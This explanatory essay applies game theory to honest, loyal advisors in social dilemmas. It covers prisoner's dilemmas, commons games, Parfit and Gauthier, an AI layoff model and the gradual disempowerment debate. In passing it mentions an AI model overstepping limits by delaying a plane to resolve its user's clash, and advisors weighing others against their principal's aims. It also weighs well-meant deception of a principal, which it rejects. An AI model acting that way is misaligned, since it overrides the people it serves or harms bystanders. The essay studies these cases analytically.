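# Why honest advice to each player in a social dilemma still recommends defection

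## Loyal advisors and social dilemmas: the basic ideas

In a social dilemma, the choices that are best for each party individually leave all of them worse off than mutual restraint would. Two rival firms developing the same technology can face one. Each firm can show restraint, say by spending another year on testing before release, or it can race to market. Both firms would rather neither raced than both did. But each firm's best outcome is to race alone, and its worst is to be the only one that waits. Game theorists describe price wars, arms races and overgrazed pastures in the same terms.

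Suppose each firm now has an advisor, human or AI, that tells the firm the truth, knows the situation well and is on the firm's side. In the simplest version of the story, each advisor, doing its job properly, recommends racing, even though the race hurts both firms.

### Two advisors in a prisoner's dilemma

Suppose each firm gets 2 if both restrain and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. In the table, the first number in each cell is the payoff to the firm that picks the row. "Defecting" is the general term for giving up the mutual benefit for private gain, which for these firms means racing.

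| | Rival restrains | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm restrains** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Firm defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A game with this ordering of payoffs is a prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in early 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story of two suspects in separate cells, each of whom does better by confessing. Osborne (2002), in *Nash Equilibrium*, a textbook chapter, uses the same four numbers and then gives a version with two firms that set prices. Both earn $1,000 if both charge a high price and $600 if both charge a low one. A firm that undercuts alone earns $1,200 while the other loses $200. This is also a prisoner's dilemma, because the dollar amounts come in the same order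 as 3, 2, 1 and 0, and only the order matters.

The first firm's advisor doesn't know what the rival will do, so it checks both cases. If the rival restrains, restraining earns 2 and racing earns 3. If the rival races, restraining earns 0 and racing earns 1. Racing earns more either way, so the advisor recommends it. A move that is better for a player than any other, whatever the other players do, is called a dominant strategy. The rival's advisor reasons the same way, so both firms race and each earns 1.

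Neither firm can now do better by changing its choice alone. A firm that switched to restraint while the other kept racing would fall from 1 to 0. A set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own is called a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash, and mutual racing is the only one in this game. Yet if both firms switched together, both would go from 1 to 2. Economists call a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off a Pareto improvement. The lecture notes *Nash Equilibria and Pareto Efficient Outcomes* show that mutual defection is the only one of the four outcomes from which a Pareto improvement is possible. Any move away from an outcome with a lone defector, for instance, leaves that defector worse off. So two advisors who each serve their own firm faultlessly lead the firms to the only outcome that both would agree to leave.

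"Nobody worse off" refers only to the players. When two companies stop undercutting each other, they act as a cartel, and their customers pay more. Whether the players can achieve mutual restraint is a separate question from whether it helps or harms outsiders.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument requires only that each player know its own payoffs, because defection is dominant for both sides. The advisor therefore doesn't need to know the rival's payoffs or whether the rival is rational. Even a perfect forecast of the rival's choice wouldn't change the advice. If the rival is going to restrain, the advisor recommends racing for a payoff of 3, and if the rival is going to race, it recommends racing for a payoff of 1.

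Most AI models tested also defect when they play for one side. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six language models this game, with these payoffs, along with three other social dilemmas, and told each model to maximize its own points. The models from 2025 almost always defected, including the one that answered without step-by-step reasoning. The exception was the older GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time in most of the games. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports the same pattern across nine models in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, again with GPT-4o as the exception. These models were making the choice themselves, not advising someone else, but a model that reliably defects when told to serve one player would presumably recommend defection to that player too.

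### A commons game

In many dilemmas, players choose how much to take, and a model with only two moves captures that choice crudely. The best-known case is the pasture in Garrett Hardin's 1968 article on the tragedy of the commons. A herdsman who adds a cow gets all the income from it but shares the damage to the grass with everyone else, so each herdsman keeps adding cows.

A small game has the same structure. Each player picks an extraction level *e*, such as the number of days it fishes a shared lake. Each unit of extraction yields 60 minus the players' total extraction, so a day of fishing brings in less the more anyone fishes. A player earns *e* × (60 − total extraction).

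Take two players, and suppose that the other one extracts *t*. A player who extracts *e* earns

*e*(60 − *t* − *e*) = (60 − *t*)*e* − *e*².

This rises at first and then falls. It peaks where its slope, 60 − *t* − 2*e*, is zero, which gives

*e* = (60 − *t*)/2.

The best reply is to take half of what the other player leaves. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's level is the best reply to the other's. If both take the same amount, *e* = (60 − *e*)/2, so *e* = 20, and the pair of equations has no other solution. Total extraction is 40, each unit yields 20, and each player earns 400. A player who alone moved to 19 or 21 would earn 399.

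The two players' joint earnings depend only on their total extraction, *E*, and equal *E*(60 − *E*), which peaks at 900 when *E* = 30. If they split this total evenly, each extracts 15 units and earns 450. If both cut back from 20 units to 15, each earns 50 more, which is a Pareto improvement.

An arrangement in which each player takes 15 units doesn't hold, because either player can gain by taking more. A player that takes a sixteenth unit earns 16 × 29 = 464, a gain of 14, while the other player drops to 15 × 29 = 435, a loss of 15. The pair is worse off by 1, but the player deciding whether to take the extra unit bears none of the other's loss. A loyal advisor would recommend taking 22.5 units, the best reply to 15, which earns 506.25 and leaves the other player with 337.50.

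The equilibrium outcome gets worse as the number of players grows. The general solution in *Nash Equilibria and Pareto Efficient Outcomes* implies that *n* players in this game each take 60/(*n* + 1) in equilibrium. With five players, each would take 10 and earn 100, whereas an even share of the joint optimum would be 180.

In the commons game, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, no extraction level is dominant, so the advisor can't say how much to extract without some idea of what the other player will do. The best choice is 30 against a player who takes nothing and 15 against a player who takes 30. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between dilemmas in which dominant moves produce the bad outcome and dilemmas in which the bad outcome is the only equilibrium but doesn't result from dominant moves. If 15 and 20 were the only levels allowed, the commons game would be an ordinary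 prisoner's dilemma, with 20 as defection. Each player would get 450 if both took 15 and 400 if both took 20. If only one took 20, that player would get 500 and the other 375.

It can work this out from incentives alone if it assumes enough. Nobody should take more than 30, since that is the best level even when the other player takes nothing. If the other player will take at most 30, then taking less than 15 is a mistake. If the other player will therefore take at least 15, then taking more than 22.5 is a mistake, and the range keeps shrinking toward 20 with each further step. Each step requires a bit more confidence that the other player reasons well and expects the same of its opponent, whereas the prisoner's dilemma requires no such confidence.

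### Facts, predictions and recommendations

The principal is the person, firm or state that receives the advice and makes the choice. An advisor can give its principal facts about payoffs ("racing alone is worth 3"), a prediction ("the rival will race") or a recommendation ("race"). These are different things, though people tend to group them together as good advice. A recommendation depends on the facts, the principal's aims and, in games like the commons, the prediction.

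Osborne builds the idea of a Nash equilibrium from two of these parts: each player picks the best action given a belief about what the others will do, and every such belief is correct. An advisor that improves its principal's predictions supplies the second part. This usually benefits the principal individually, but it can make the players worse off as a group. Suppose both players in the commons game wrongly expect the other to take 30. Each one's best reply is then 15, so their mistake leads them to the joint optimum, where they earn 450 each. If both then get advisors that predict accurately, the only pair of choices in which each player correctly predicts the other and replies in their own interest is 20 and 20. Each player then earns 400, which is 50 less than before, even though both advisors were honest and gave good advice.

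In the prisoner's dilemma, predicting the other player's move does not change the advisor's recommendation, which is to defect in either case. The advisor does need to know the payoffs, because they determine whether the principal is in a prisoner's dilemma at all.

### What honest, informed and loyal mean

An honest advisor tells its principal what it believes to be true and does not mislead by omission. This excludes well-meant deception, such as exaggerating the dangers of racing to keep its firm from racing, even if that might do the world some good.

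An informed advisor knows how the game works and what each outcome is worth to its principal. In a game like the commons, it also knows enough about the other side to predict what it will do. It doesn't have to see the rival's move first, which no one can do in either game because the players choose at the same time. An informed advisor may also know that both firms would be better off restraining, but that knowledge doesn't let it make the other firm restrain.

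A loyal advisor recommends whatever best serves its principal's aims. In *AI loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) call an AI system loyal to the degree that its design minimizes and discloses conflicts of interest and puts the user's interests first. They model this loyalty on that of doctors, lawyers and financial advisors, and they think an AI could be more loyal than any of these, since it presumably has no salary or pride to protect. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023; a fiduciary is someone with a legal duty to act for another's benefit) ties loyalty to the principal's best interests, on the grounds that instructions to an AI always leave gaps. This standard rules out an advisor that follows the letter of a request against its principal's interests.

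Actual AI products may be much less loyal than this. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that AI agents, which are developed by for-profit companies, do not by default show their users the "single-minded loyalty" that people expect of human agents. Assuming loyal advisors is therefore generous, but it is useful because if two firms with perfectly loyal advisors still race, disloyal advice can't be the explanation.

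An assistant can be loyal to its user without being ruthless toward others. Aguirre and colleagues discuss an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a user has accidentally promised the same evening to his wife, for their anniversary, and to a visiting secretary-general. The AI resolves the conflict by delaying the secretary-general's plane. Aguirre and colleagues reply that a truly loyal assistant would reflect its user's values and manners, and so would consider other people because the user would.

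The same point applies to the two firms. Suppose each firm values its rival's payoff at a fraction *w* of its own. Against a rival that restrains, restraint is worth 2 + 2*w* and racing is worth 3. Against a rival that races, restraint is worth 3*w* and racing is worth 1 + *w*. Restraint is worth more in both cases if *w* is above one half, and a loyal advisor would then recommend it. But the firms would no longer be in a dilemma. As Tewolde and colleagues make explicit, the payoffs in such games are already supposed to include everything the player cares about. If the payoffs are still 3, 2, 1 and 0 after the firm has counted its concern for others, a loyal advisor recommends defection to a kind principal just as it does to a selfish one.

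Loyalty does exclude an advisor that puts its own weight on other people's interests. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that more advanced assistants might have to give others some minimum weight. If that minimum were above one half and the firm cared only about its own payoff, the advisor would recommend restraint, and following that advice would lower the firm's payoff by 1 whatever the rival did. Such an advisor might be good for the world, but the firm would have an obvious reason to replace it.

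### When the truth changes the outcome

People who think about AI disagree about how much loyal advisors would help. In a LessWrong discussion under *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, a co-author of the paper being discussed argued that giving each person a fully aligned AI representative would not necessarily solve collective action problems in people's favor. The commenter was unsure, and thought the answer depended mainly on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. The example was a group of local governments in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the arms race, but they might also get drawn into races to commit first, or reject a complicated power-sharing deal for fear of where it would eventually lead.

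Greater intelligence can bring truthful advice, along with new ways to bargain and make commitments. Considering truthful advice alone, we can ask when it changes the equilibrium and when it only leaves the defector better informed. Both can happen in the game the two firms play. Suppose both believe that racing alone is worth 3, when the true figure is 1.5 once accidents are counted. After their advisors correct them, restraint is the best reply to restraint, and mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium alongside mutual racing (game theorists call this a stag hunt). Now suppose the true figure is 3, but both firms believe it is 1.5 and are restraining. Equally honest and loyal advisors will correct them, and both firms will race.

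## The argument for defection, premise by premise

If racing alone really is worth 3, both firms' loyal advisors recommend racing. Their recommendation rests on five premises.

1. The payoffs include everything the principal cares about.
2. The principal's choice has no effect on what the others choose.
3. The players meet only once, and nobody can enforce an agreement between them.
4. Defecting is the dominant strategy.
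5. A loyal advisor recommends whatever best serves its principal's aims.

It follows that every player's advisor should recommend defection, and that an advisor who does so has made no mistake.

The first three premises ensure that the payoff table leaves nothing out. If racing this year set off a price war next year, or broke a contract that carried a penalty, racing alone would be worth less than 3 and defection might not be dominant. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, therefore reserves the name "prisoner's dilemma" for cases in which defecting is better for each player immediately, in the long term, and on the whole.

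The argument also works with a slightly weaker version of premise 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that defection needs to be dominant for only one of the two players, provided that the other knows this. Suppose racing alone is worth 3 to the first firm but only 1.5 to the second. The second firm would then prefer to restrain if the first did. But its advisor can work out that the first firm will race, and against a racing rival restraint is worth 0 and racing is worth 1. Both firms still race, but the second firm's advisor has to know the first firm's payoffs and trust that firm to act on them.

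### Is the advice wrong or only unfortunate?

Parfit answers the objection that advice must be mistaken if everyone is worse off when everyone follows it. He distinguishes two ways a theory about what to do can defeat itself. A theory is directly *individually* self-defeating if a person who successfully follows it is certain to achieve their own aims less well as a result. It is directly *collectively* self-defeating if, when everyone in a group successfully follows it, each is certain to achieve their own aims less well than if nobody had.

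In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects always gets more than they would have got by restraining, so the theory that each person should do whatever is best for themselves is not individually self-defeating. But it is collectively self-defeating, because two players who follow it get 1 each, while two who ignore it get 2 each.

Parfit imagines a group of people who all restrain themselves. They tell a self-interested group that they do better, even by the standard of self-interest. He grants that together they do better. But each of them does worse than they could have done, because each gave up a payoff of 3 to get 2. Their good results come from their neighbors' restraint, and their own restraint only lowers their payoffs. The self-interest theory is about what one person should do, not about what happens when everybody follows it. If the question were which code of conduct to teach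 in schools, even self-interested people would vote for some form of morality. So a loyal advisor's recommendation to defect can be both correct and regrettable.

Parfit is harder on duties of loyalty. In his Prisoner's Lawyer's Dilemma, the prisoners' lawyers make the choice. If both prisoners confess, each serves ten years, and if both stay silent, each serves two. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves twelve. If each lawyer puts their own client first, both clients confess, and each serves eight more years than if both had stayed silent. The lawyers are acting from a moral duty to their clients, not selfishness. Parfit thinks a moral theory, unlike a theory of individual rationality, has to work when everyone follows it, because it is meant to settle how we should all act. He would revise the duty so that each lawyer should stop giving priority to their own client if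 they believe that enough others (here, the other lawyer) will do the same for all of those lawyers' clients to come out ahead.

On this view, a loyal advisor gives the right answer to a firm that wants to know what to do in a single dilemma. But a professional body that writes one rule of loyalty for all advisors is choosing a collective code, and undivided loyalty may be a poor one. Budolfson (2024), in *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively Self-Defeating*, disputes Parfit's requirement that a moral theory never defeat itself in this way. If Budolfson is right, the lawyers' case shows that undivided loyalty has a drawback, but not that it is a mistake.

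### Gauthier: choosing what kind of player to be

The philosopher David Gauthier thinks that the argument goes wrong at the step from "this has the higher payoff" to "choose this". In *The Incompleat Egoist* (1983), he first states the defector's defense, which is that the defector picks the best reply to what others do and can do no more. If the result is poor, other people's choices are to blame, and the remedy is to change the payoffs through sanctions. Gauthier objects that a person's way of choosing affects the situations that person meets. A known defector will find few people willing to restrain themselves.

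In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier proposes a different disposition, which he calls constrained maximization. A player with this disposition shows restraint when they expect the other player to, and defects otherwise. Mintoff (1993) goes through the argument in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, and it can be restated with the two firms' payoffs. Suppose that everyone can see everyone else's disposition, and that a rival is a conditional cooperator with probability *p*. A firm that always races gets 1 from every rival, because conditional cooperators recognize it and race too. A firm that cooperates conditionally gets 2 from other conditional cooperators and 1 from the rest, or 1 + *p* on average. A firm that could choose its disposition would therefore choose conditional cooperation. Gauthier concludes that it is also rational to act on that disposition when the time comes, even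 though racing would then get the firm 3. The argument doesn't depend on reputation, since Gauthier applies it to people who will face only one such dilemma in their lives.

It does depend on dispositions being visible enough. Gauthier says that conditional cooperation may be a disadvantage unless cooperators can identify one another and pick out defectors, and a rough calculation shows how good they have to be at it. Suppose that two conditional cooperators recognize each other with probability *r*, and otherwise both race. Suppose also that a conditional cooperator mistakes a committed racer for one of its own kind with probability *m*, in which case it gets 0 and the racer gets 3. Then

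conditional cooperator's average = 1 + *pr* − (1 − *p*)*m*

committed racer's average = 1 + 2*pm*.

The cooperator does better if *r*/*m* is greater than 1 + 1/*p*. If half of all firms are conditional cooperators, they must recognize one another more than three times as often as they mistake a racer for a conditional cooperator. If one firm in ten is a conditional cooperator, the ratio must be above eleven.

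The standard reply is that it would be even better to look like a cooperator and still race. Parfit (2001) makes this point in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, and the payoffs support it, since a racer who passes for a cooperator gets 3 while a sincere cooperator gets 2. Gauthier answers that pretense may fail because other people are good at detecting it, or may be too great a strain to keep up. This is an empirical claim that will be true of only some players.

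Parfit also argues that, even if nobody could pretend, it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it. In his example, two people live on a desert island, and one tries to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb. The second person sensibly protects his freedom by making himself into someone who visibly ignores threats. Then the first person, in a momentary lapse, threatens to blow them both up over a coconut. Parfit thinks it would plainly be irrational to ignore that threat, even though it was rational to become someone who would. Gauthier came to accept that people needn't stick to a disposition that has turned out badly for them, but Parfit argues that this concession also undermines the case for keeping promises. Being trustworthy helps a person negotiate a deal, but once the other side has done its part, that person would often do better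 to stop being trustworthy for just long enough to break the promise.

A loyal advisor's recommendation depends on when it is given. Before rivals have formed their expectations, the advisor might well recommend that the firm become a conditional cooperator. At the moment of choice, if the firm is still free to race, the advisor would recommend racing. A rival that knows the firm will always follow its advisor can foresee this, so it has no reason to treat the firm as a cooperator. Gauthier's argument makes a good case for being unable to follow the advice to race, but it doesn't show that the advice is wrong.

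Even sincere cooperators face two further difficulties. Mintoff describes two people who each show restraint only if they expect the other to. Both can know this about each other and still defect, because neither has an initial reason to expect restraint. Defining a conditional cooperator as someone who shows restraint with other conditional cooperators would give them that reason, but the definition is circular. The philosopher Richmond Campbell suggested instead showing restraint with anyone who would reciprocate it if they moved second.

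The other difficulty is that the calculation treats *p* as fixed. *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen, 1994) argues that Gauthier's reasoning may apply only to one rational player who joins a population of simple rule-followers. By the formulas above, a lone conditional cooperator among committed racers averages 1 − *m* and would do better to race. If everyone else is a conditional cooperator, a firm does better to be one too as long as *r* is more than twice *m*. When all the firms choose their dispositions at once, each has to guess what the others will choose.

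### When the principal cares about others

Premise 1 fails if the table records only money and the principal cares about something else. As the previous section showed, a firm that values its rival's payoff at more than half its own is not in a dilemma. General kindness doesn't remove the dilemma unless it extends to the other player.

In Parfit's example, two strangers who can't communicate each have four children in mortal danger. Each parent can save either one of their own children or three of the other's. Whatever the other parent does, saving their own child leaves each parent with one more surviving child. If both do so, two children live, but six would have lived if each had saved the other's. Neither parent is selfish, yet an advisor loyal to either would give the same recommendation as the firms' advisors. A government that cares only about its citizens, or a charity that cares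 only about its beneficiaries, can be in the same position.

A principal may also care about how it acts. Parfit lists trustworthiness and a reluctance to free-ride among the motives that get people out of dilemmas, and he allows that acting on them may leave a person worse off. For a founder who would rather lose money than break a promise, a loyal advisor would recommend restraint if loyalty means serving the founder's aims, but racing if it means serving only the founder's material interests.

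### When one choice affects another

Parfit thinks premise 2 is rarely true of two players, because each seldom has to make a final choice before learning what the other chose. He uses the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union as an example. If each state could develop new weapons in secret, the premise might hold for research. It is much less plausible for production and deployment, which the other side can observe and respond to.

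Being able to observe the other firm's choice doesn't by itself produce restraint. Suppose the first firm irrevocably announces its choice before the second chooses. Racing is still dominant for the second firm, so its loyal advisor recommends racing whatever the first has announced. The first firm's advisor foresees this, and both firms race. The first firm gains from restraint only if the second is disposed to return it, perhaps because the two will meet again or because the second cares about reciprocating. Some philosophers deny premise 2 in another way, by arguing that two sufficiently similar reasoners should expect to make the same choice even if neither can observe the other.

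### Why promises don't help

Even if neither firm wants the race, talking may not help them avoid it. Game theorists call communication that is free and binds nobody cheap talk. In a prisoner's dilemma it can't change what a loyal advisor recommends, because it can change only the principal's belief about what the rival will do. Suppose a firm initially sees a 10 percent chance that its rival will show restraint. Restraint is then worth 0.2 on average and racing 1.2. After a speech from the rival's chief executive, the firm puts the chance at 90 percent, which makes restraint worth 1.8 and racing 2.8. Racing is better by exactly 1 in both cases, as it would be at any other probability.

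The firm also has little reason to believe the speech. A rival gains 2 if the firm restrains, whether the rival itself plans to race or restrain, so it would make the same promise in either case. Gauthier notes that a clear-headed egoist has a motive to preach against egoism, in the hope of persuading others. Honest advisors on both sides wouldn't change this. If each told the other firm what it was going to recommend, both would say racing.

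Parfit reaches the same conclusion about large groups of purely self-interested people, who have no use for promises because each would do better by breaking theirs. Trustworthy people can each promise to restrain themselves on condition that everyone else promises the same, and each has a reason to join because the agreement takes effect only if everyone joins. In the two firms' game, such promises would work if each firm's aversion to breaking its word outweighed the 1 it gains by racing. Talking would then have an effect, but only because premise 1 was false of a table that left out this aversion. The two lawyers could escape in the same way, because if both keep their promises, each serves their own client best by promising silence in exchange for the other's silence.

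### Advice about changing the game

So far the advisor has had to recommend one of two moves, but a good advisor would presumably also ask whether the firm could get out of the dilemma. Suppose the firms can sign a contract that fines any firm 1.5 for racing. Under that contract, restraint is dominant, because it yields 2 rather than 1.5 against a rival that restrains, and 0 rather than −0.5 against a rival that races.

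Both advisors would recommend signing. If the contract takes effect only when both firms sign, a firm that signs gets 2 instead of 1 if its rival signs too, and loses nothing if its rival refuses. So advisors who would recommend racing today would, with equal loyalty, recommend a contract that prevents it. Premise 3 excludes this option, and it is a substantial assumption to make about firms in a country with working courts. (Whether the courts should enforce such a contract depends on what it does to the firms' customers.)

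With many players, setting up the enforcement can itself be a dilemma. Gauthier adapts an example from the political scientist Russell Hardin in which each of ten people can pay $5 to give all ten a benefit of $1. If everyone pays, each person comes out $5 ahead. But each payer gets back only $1 from their own payment, so each does $4 better by not paying, whatever the others do. If the payments fund a campaign for a law against defecting, each person's loyal advisor would recommend not paying. Parfit thinks this obstacle may be small in a well-organized democracy, where it can be enough for voters to understand the original dilemma. He considers it much greater between states, which have no government above them, and gives the spread of nuclear weapons as an example.

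An advisor might also find a third move. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a version of the game in which either player can decline to play, which gives both a payoff between those of mutual defection and mutual restraint. If that payoff is 1.5, declining is the best reply to a defector, so defection is no longer dominant and mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. Mutual restraint isn't an equilibrium either, because defecting against a player who restrains still yields 3 rather than 2. The players end up with 1.5 each, which is more than the 1 they would get from mutual defection but less than the 2 from mutual restraint.

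### Which premise each escape denies

Every known way to avoid the argument's conclusion requires at least one of its premises to be false. Accurate advice can reveal a false premise, but it can't make a true one false.

| Way out | Premise it denies |
|---|---|
| The principal cares enough about the other players, or about keeping its word | 1 |
| Similar reasoners can expect to make the same choice | 2 |
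| Rivals can see the principal's disposition and respond to it | 2 |
| The players will meet again and can answer each other's moves | 2 and 3 |
| A court or government enforces an agreement | 3 |
| The players hand their moves to a mediator that plays for them | 3 |
| The true payoffs make restraint the best reply to some of the rival's moves | 4 |
| The players can decline to play | 4 |
| The principal sticks to a useful disposition even when breaking it would pay | 5, if "best serves" applies to each separate act |
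| Advisors follow a shared code that limits their loyalty | 5 |
| Advisors recommend the action their principal would want everyone to take | 5 |

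## Delegating more work to AI: a dilemma in which everyone sees the cost

A firm that replaces an employee with AI saves money, but the employee loses income they were spending. If enough firms do this, they may lose more in sales than they save in wages. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presents a model in which every firm foresees this perfectly and all of them still automate too much. Automating is the dominant strategy in the model, so a loyal advisor recommends it to every firm.

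### How the trap works

Suppose *N* identical firms sell the same product. Each starts with one worker per task and chooses what fraction *a* of its tasks to hand to AI. The result depends on three quantities:

- *s* is what a firm saves by automating one task, which is the wage minus the cost of the AI.
- *ℓ* is what the whole sector loses in sales when one worker loses a job. It equals the wage, times the share of it that the worker doesn't recover through a new job or benefits, times the share of income that workers spend on the sector's product.
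- *k* measures how quickly tasks get harder to automate. Automating a fraction *a* costs an extra *ka*²/2 per task.

The firms split the sector's sales equally. A firm that automates a task therefore keeps all of *s* but bears only *ℓ*/*N* of the lost sales, and its rivals bear the rest. Compared with a world without automation, its profit per task changes by

*a*(*s* − *ℓ*/*N*) − *ka*²/2 − (*ℓ*/*N*) × (the sum of the other firms' fractions).

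The firm controls only the first two terms. Profit peaks where its slope, *s* − *ℓ*/*N* − *ka*, is zero (the first-order condition), which gives

*a* = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*.

The other firms' choices don't appear in this formula, so the advisor doesn't need to predict them. The fraction is positive only if *s* is greater than *ℓ*/*N*, that is, if the number of firms exceeds a threshold, *N*\* = *ℓ*/*s*. With fewer firms, each bears so much of the lost sales that automating isn't profitable.

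Now suppose the firms could jointly pick one fraction for everyone. Each automated task would then cost them the full *ℓ*, and the best fraction would be (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*, or zero if *s* is less than *ℓ*. When both fractions lie between 0 and 1, the gap between them is

*ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*.

The gap is zero for a monopolist and grows with the number of firms, so more competition makes the problem worse.

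Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate this with an example in which AI costs 30 percent of the wage, and workers recover 30 percent of their lost income and spend half their income in the sector. If the wage is 1, then *s* is 0.7 and *ℓ* is 0.35. With seven firms and *k* = 1, each firm automates 65 percent of its tasks, although 35 percent would be best for all of them. Automation raises each firm's profit by about 0.016 per task under the profit formula, compared with 0.061 if they all automated 35 percent.

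### Five firms and no frictions

If every task is equally easy to automate, *k* is zero and each firm automates either everything or nothing. In an example with five firms, *s* = 0.6 and *ℓ* = 1, the threshold is 1/0.6, or about 1.7 firms, well below five. Each firm that automates reduces every firm's sales, including its own, by 0.2 per task. The table gives one firm's profit per task relative to no automation.

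| | No other firm automates | All four others automate |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm restrains** | 0 | −0.8 |
| **Firm automates** | +0.4 | −0.4 |

A firm does better by 0.4 if it automates, both in the two cases in the table and when one, two or three of the others automate. All five advisors therefore recommend automating, and each firm ends up at −0.4 instead of the 0 it would have had if none had automated. This is a five-player prisoner's dilemma. It hurts workers as well as the firms' owners, whereas a price war at least benefits customers.

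### What foresight is worth

Honest advice helps a little when *k* is above zero. Suppose the seven firms in the earlier example at first ignore the effect of layoffs on sales. Each then automates *s*/*k*, or 70 percent of its tasks. Their advisors point out the lost sales, each firm accounts for its own share, and all seven cut back to 65 percent. The joint optimum is 35 percent, so the advice has removed 5 points of a 35-point excess. In general, it removes 1/*N* of the excess, which is almost nothing in a market with a thousand firms. In the five-firm example it removes nothing, because a firm that counts its own lost sales still gains 0.4 by automating.

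Promises to hold back would be cheap talk, for the reasons given in the previous section. A binding pact would work better. If four of the five firms signed one and held back, each of the four would lose 0.2 instead of 0.4. But the fifth firm would gain 0.4, so every firm would rather be the one outside the pact. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that rivals can't verify how much work a firm has automated, and that automation is expensive to reverse.

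They recommend a tax on each automated task equal to the loss it imposes on rivals, *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*). In the five-firm example, the tax is 0.8 and turns the gain of 0.4 from automating into a loss of 0.4. Nobody automates, so nobody pays the tax, and every firm gets 0 instead of −0.4. Loyal advisors would recommend supporting the tax, as they would the contract with fines in the previous section. A universal basic income or a tax on profits wouldn't change the advice about automation, because neither changes which choice earns a firm more. If only one country taxed automation, the tax might push it abroad, and governments would then face a dilemma of their own.

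### How much depends on the assumptions

The trap arises only if workers who lose their jobs also lose income. If they recover all of it, *ℓ* is zero and the firms automate the right amount. If they move to better-paid jobs, *ℓ* is negative and the firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think income losses are the realistic case, because workers displaced in the past suffered large and lasting drops in earnings. They acknowledge that economies have often created better jobs eventually, and that the effect may be too small to detect if new jobs keep pace with automation.

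Recent layoffs don't settle this. The payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 jobs in February 2026, and its chief executive said AI had made many of them unnecessary. But a company's own explanation for its layoffs is weak evidence. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, suggests that higher interest rates, over-hiring during the pandemic and remote work may also have contributed to recent job losses. Even layoffs that AI clearly caused wouldn't show that firms were in the trap. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would look for mass layoffs with falling profits, since cheaper production normally raises profits.

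The size of *ℓ* also depends on how much workers spend in their own sector. Half of their income is far too high a figure for an industry like customer support, whose employees hardly buy its services. It is more plausible for the consumer economy as a whole, but a central bank can respond when total spending falls, and the model doesn't include one. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that looking at one sector understates the problem, because layoffs in each sector reduce sales in the others.

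The all-or-nothing version also requires *s* to be less than *ℓ*. With the paper's illustrative figures for workers' spending and recovered income, AI would have to cost more than 65 percent of the wage. If it were cheaper and there were no frictions, full automation would raise every firm's profit, and only the workers would lose. The version with frictions is more robust, since a gap can remain even when AI is very cheap.

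The assumption that the firms are identical matters because it means they split the lost sales equally. In the five-firm example, a firm with 70 percent of the market would bear 0.7 of the loss to save 0.6, so its advisor would tell it not to automate, though its smaller rivals still would.

### Delegating decisions and control

In the layoff model, firms hand tasks to AI while people still make the decisions. Delegating judgment might create a similar problem. In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) argues that relying on AI can make sense for each user while degrading the standards of knowledge they all share. Hila models this as a prisoner's dilemma and expects communication and institutional norms to help.

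Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states have served people reasonably well because they needed people's work and participation. As AI becomes the more competitive option, firms and governments come under pressure to reduce human involvement, and those that resist lose out to those that don't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. Companies that grow rich from AI can use their wealth to influence the laws and public opinion that might have restrained them. None of this requires an AI to disobey anyone, so Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each AI system with its developer's intentions is not enough to stop it.

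Their argument has no payoff table, and whether it describes a social dilemma depends on what people lose by delegating. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good, because humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. If people get more of what they want even when everyone delegates, delegation is not a social dilemma.

### Would people with aligned advisors choose another path?

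In the online discussion of the paper, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that people with wise, aligned AIs would ask them what different ways of running institutions would lead to. If the answer was that humans would lose all control, people would choose something else. Greenblatt made an exception for problems that require coordination, but he didn't think losing control was mainly one of them, because shareholders, board members and politicians all want to keep their power and can each act on that wish without anyone else's cooperation. He granted that selfish power-seeking could in principle leave everyone with almost nothing, but saw no plausible way for that to happen.

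David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, agreed that an AI truly aligned with one party would look for ways to help that party out of such traps. But he worried that races to the bottom would remain hard to avoid because competition happens at many levels at once. He thought the main question was how difficult coordination would be. People might be fine if it was easy, but if it was too hard they might walk into the trap knowingly.

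So the disagreement falls under Greenblatt's exception. A shareholder who takes good advice can protect their own stake even if other shareholders ignore the advice they get. But another participant pointed out that a treaty to stop a race fails if half of the decision-makers refuse to take part, however well advised the other half are.

Kulveit returned to the question in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (June 2025), which imagines that everyone has a personal AI representative. Companies and states would presumably have them too, and could pay for more computing power. Wealthy companies already hire better lawyers than individuals can, but Kulveit thinks the imbalance would get worse. Today a person who takes on a company faces other humans and may outwit them. A cheap AI model facing an expensive one would probably lose. Companies also struggle to combine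 the knowledge of many employees, and AI could remove that handicap.

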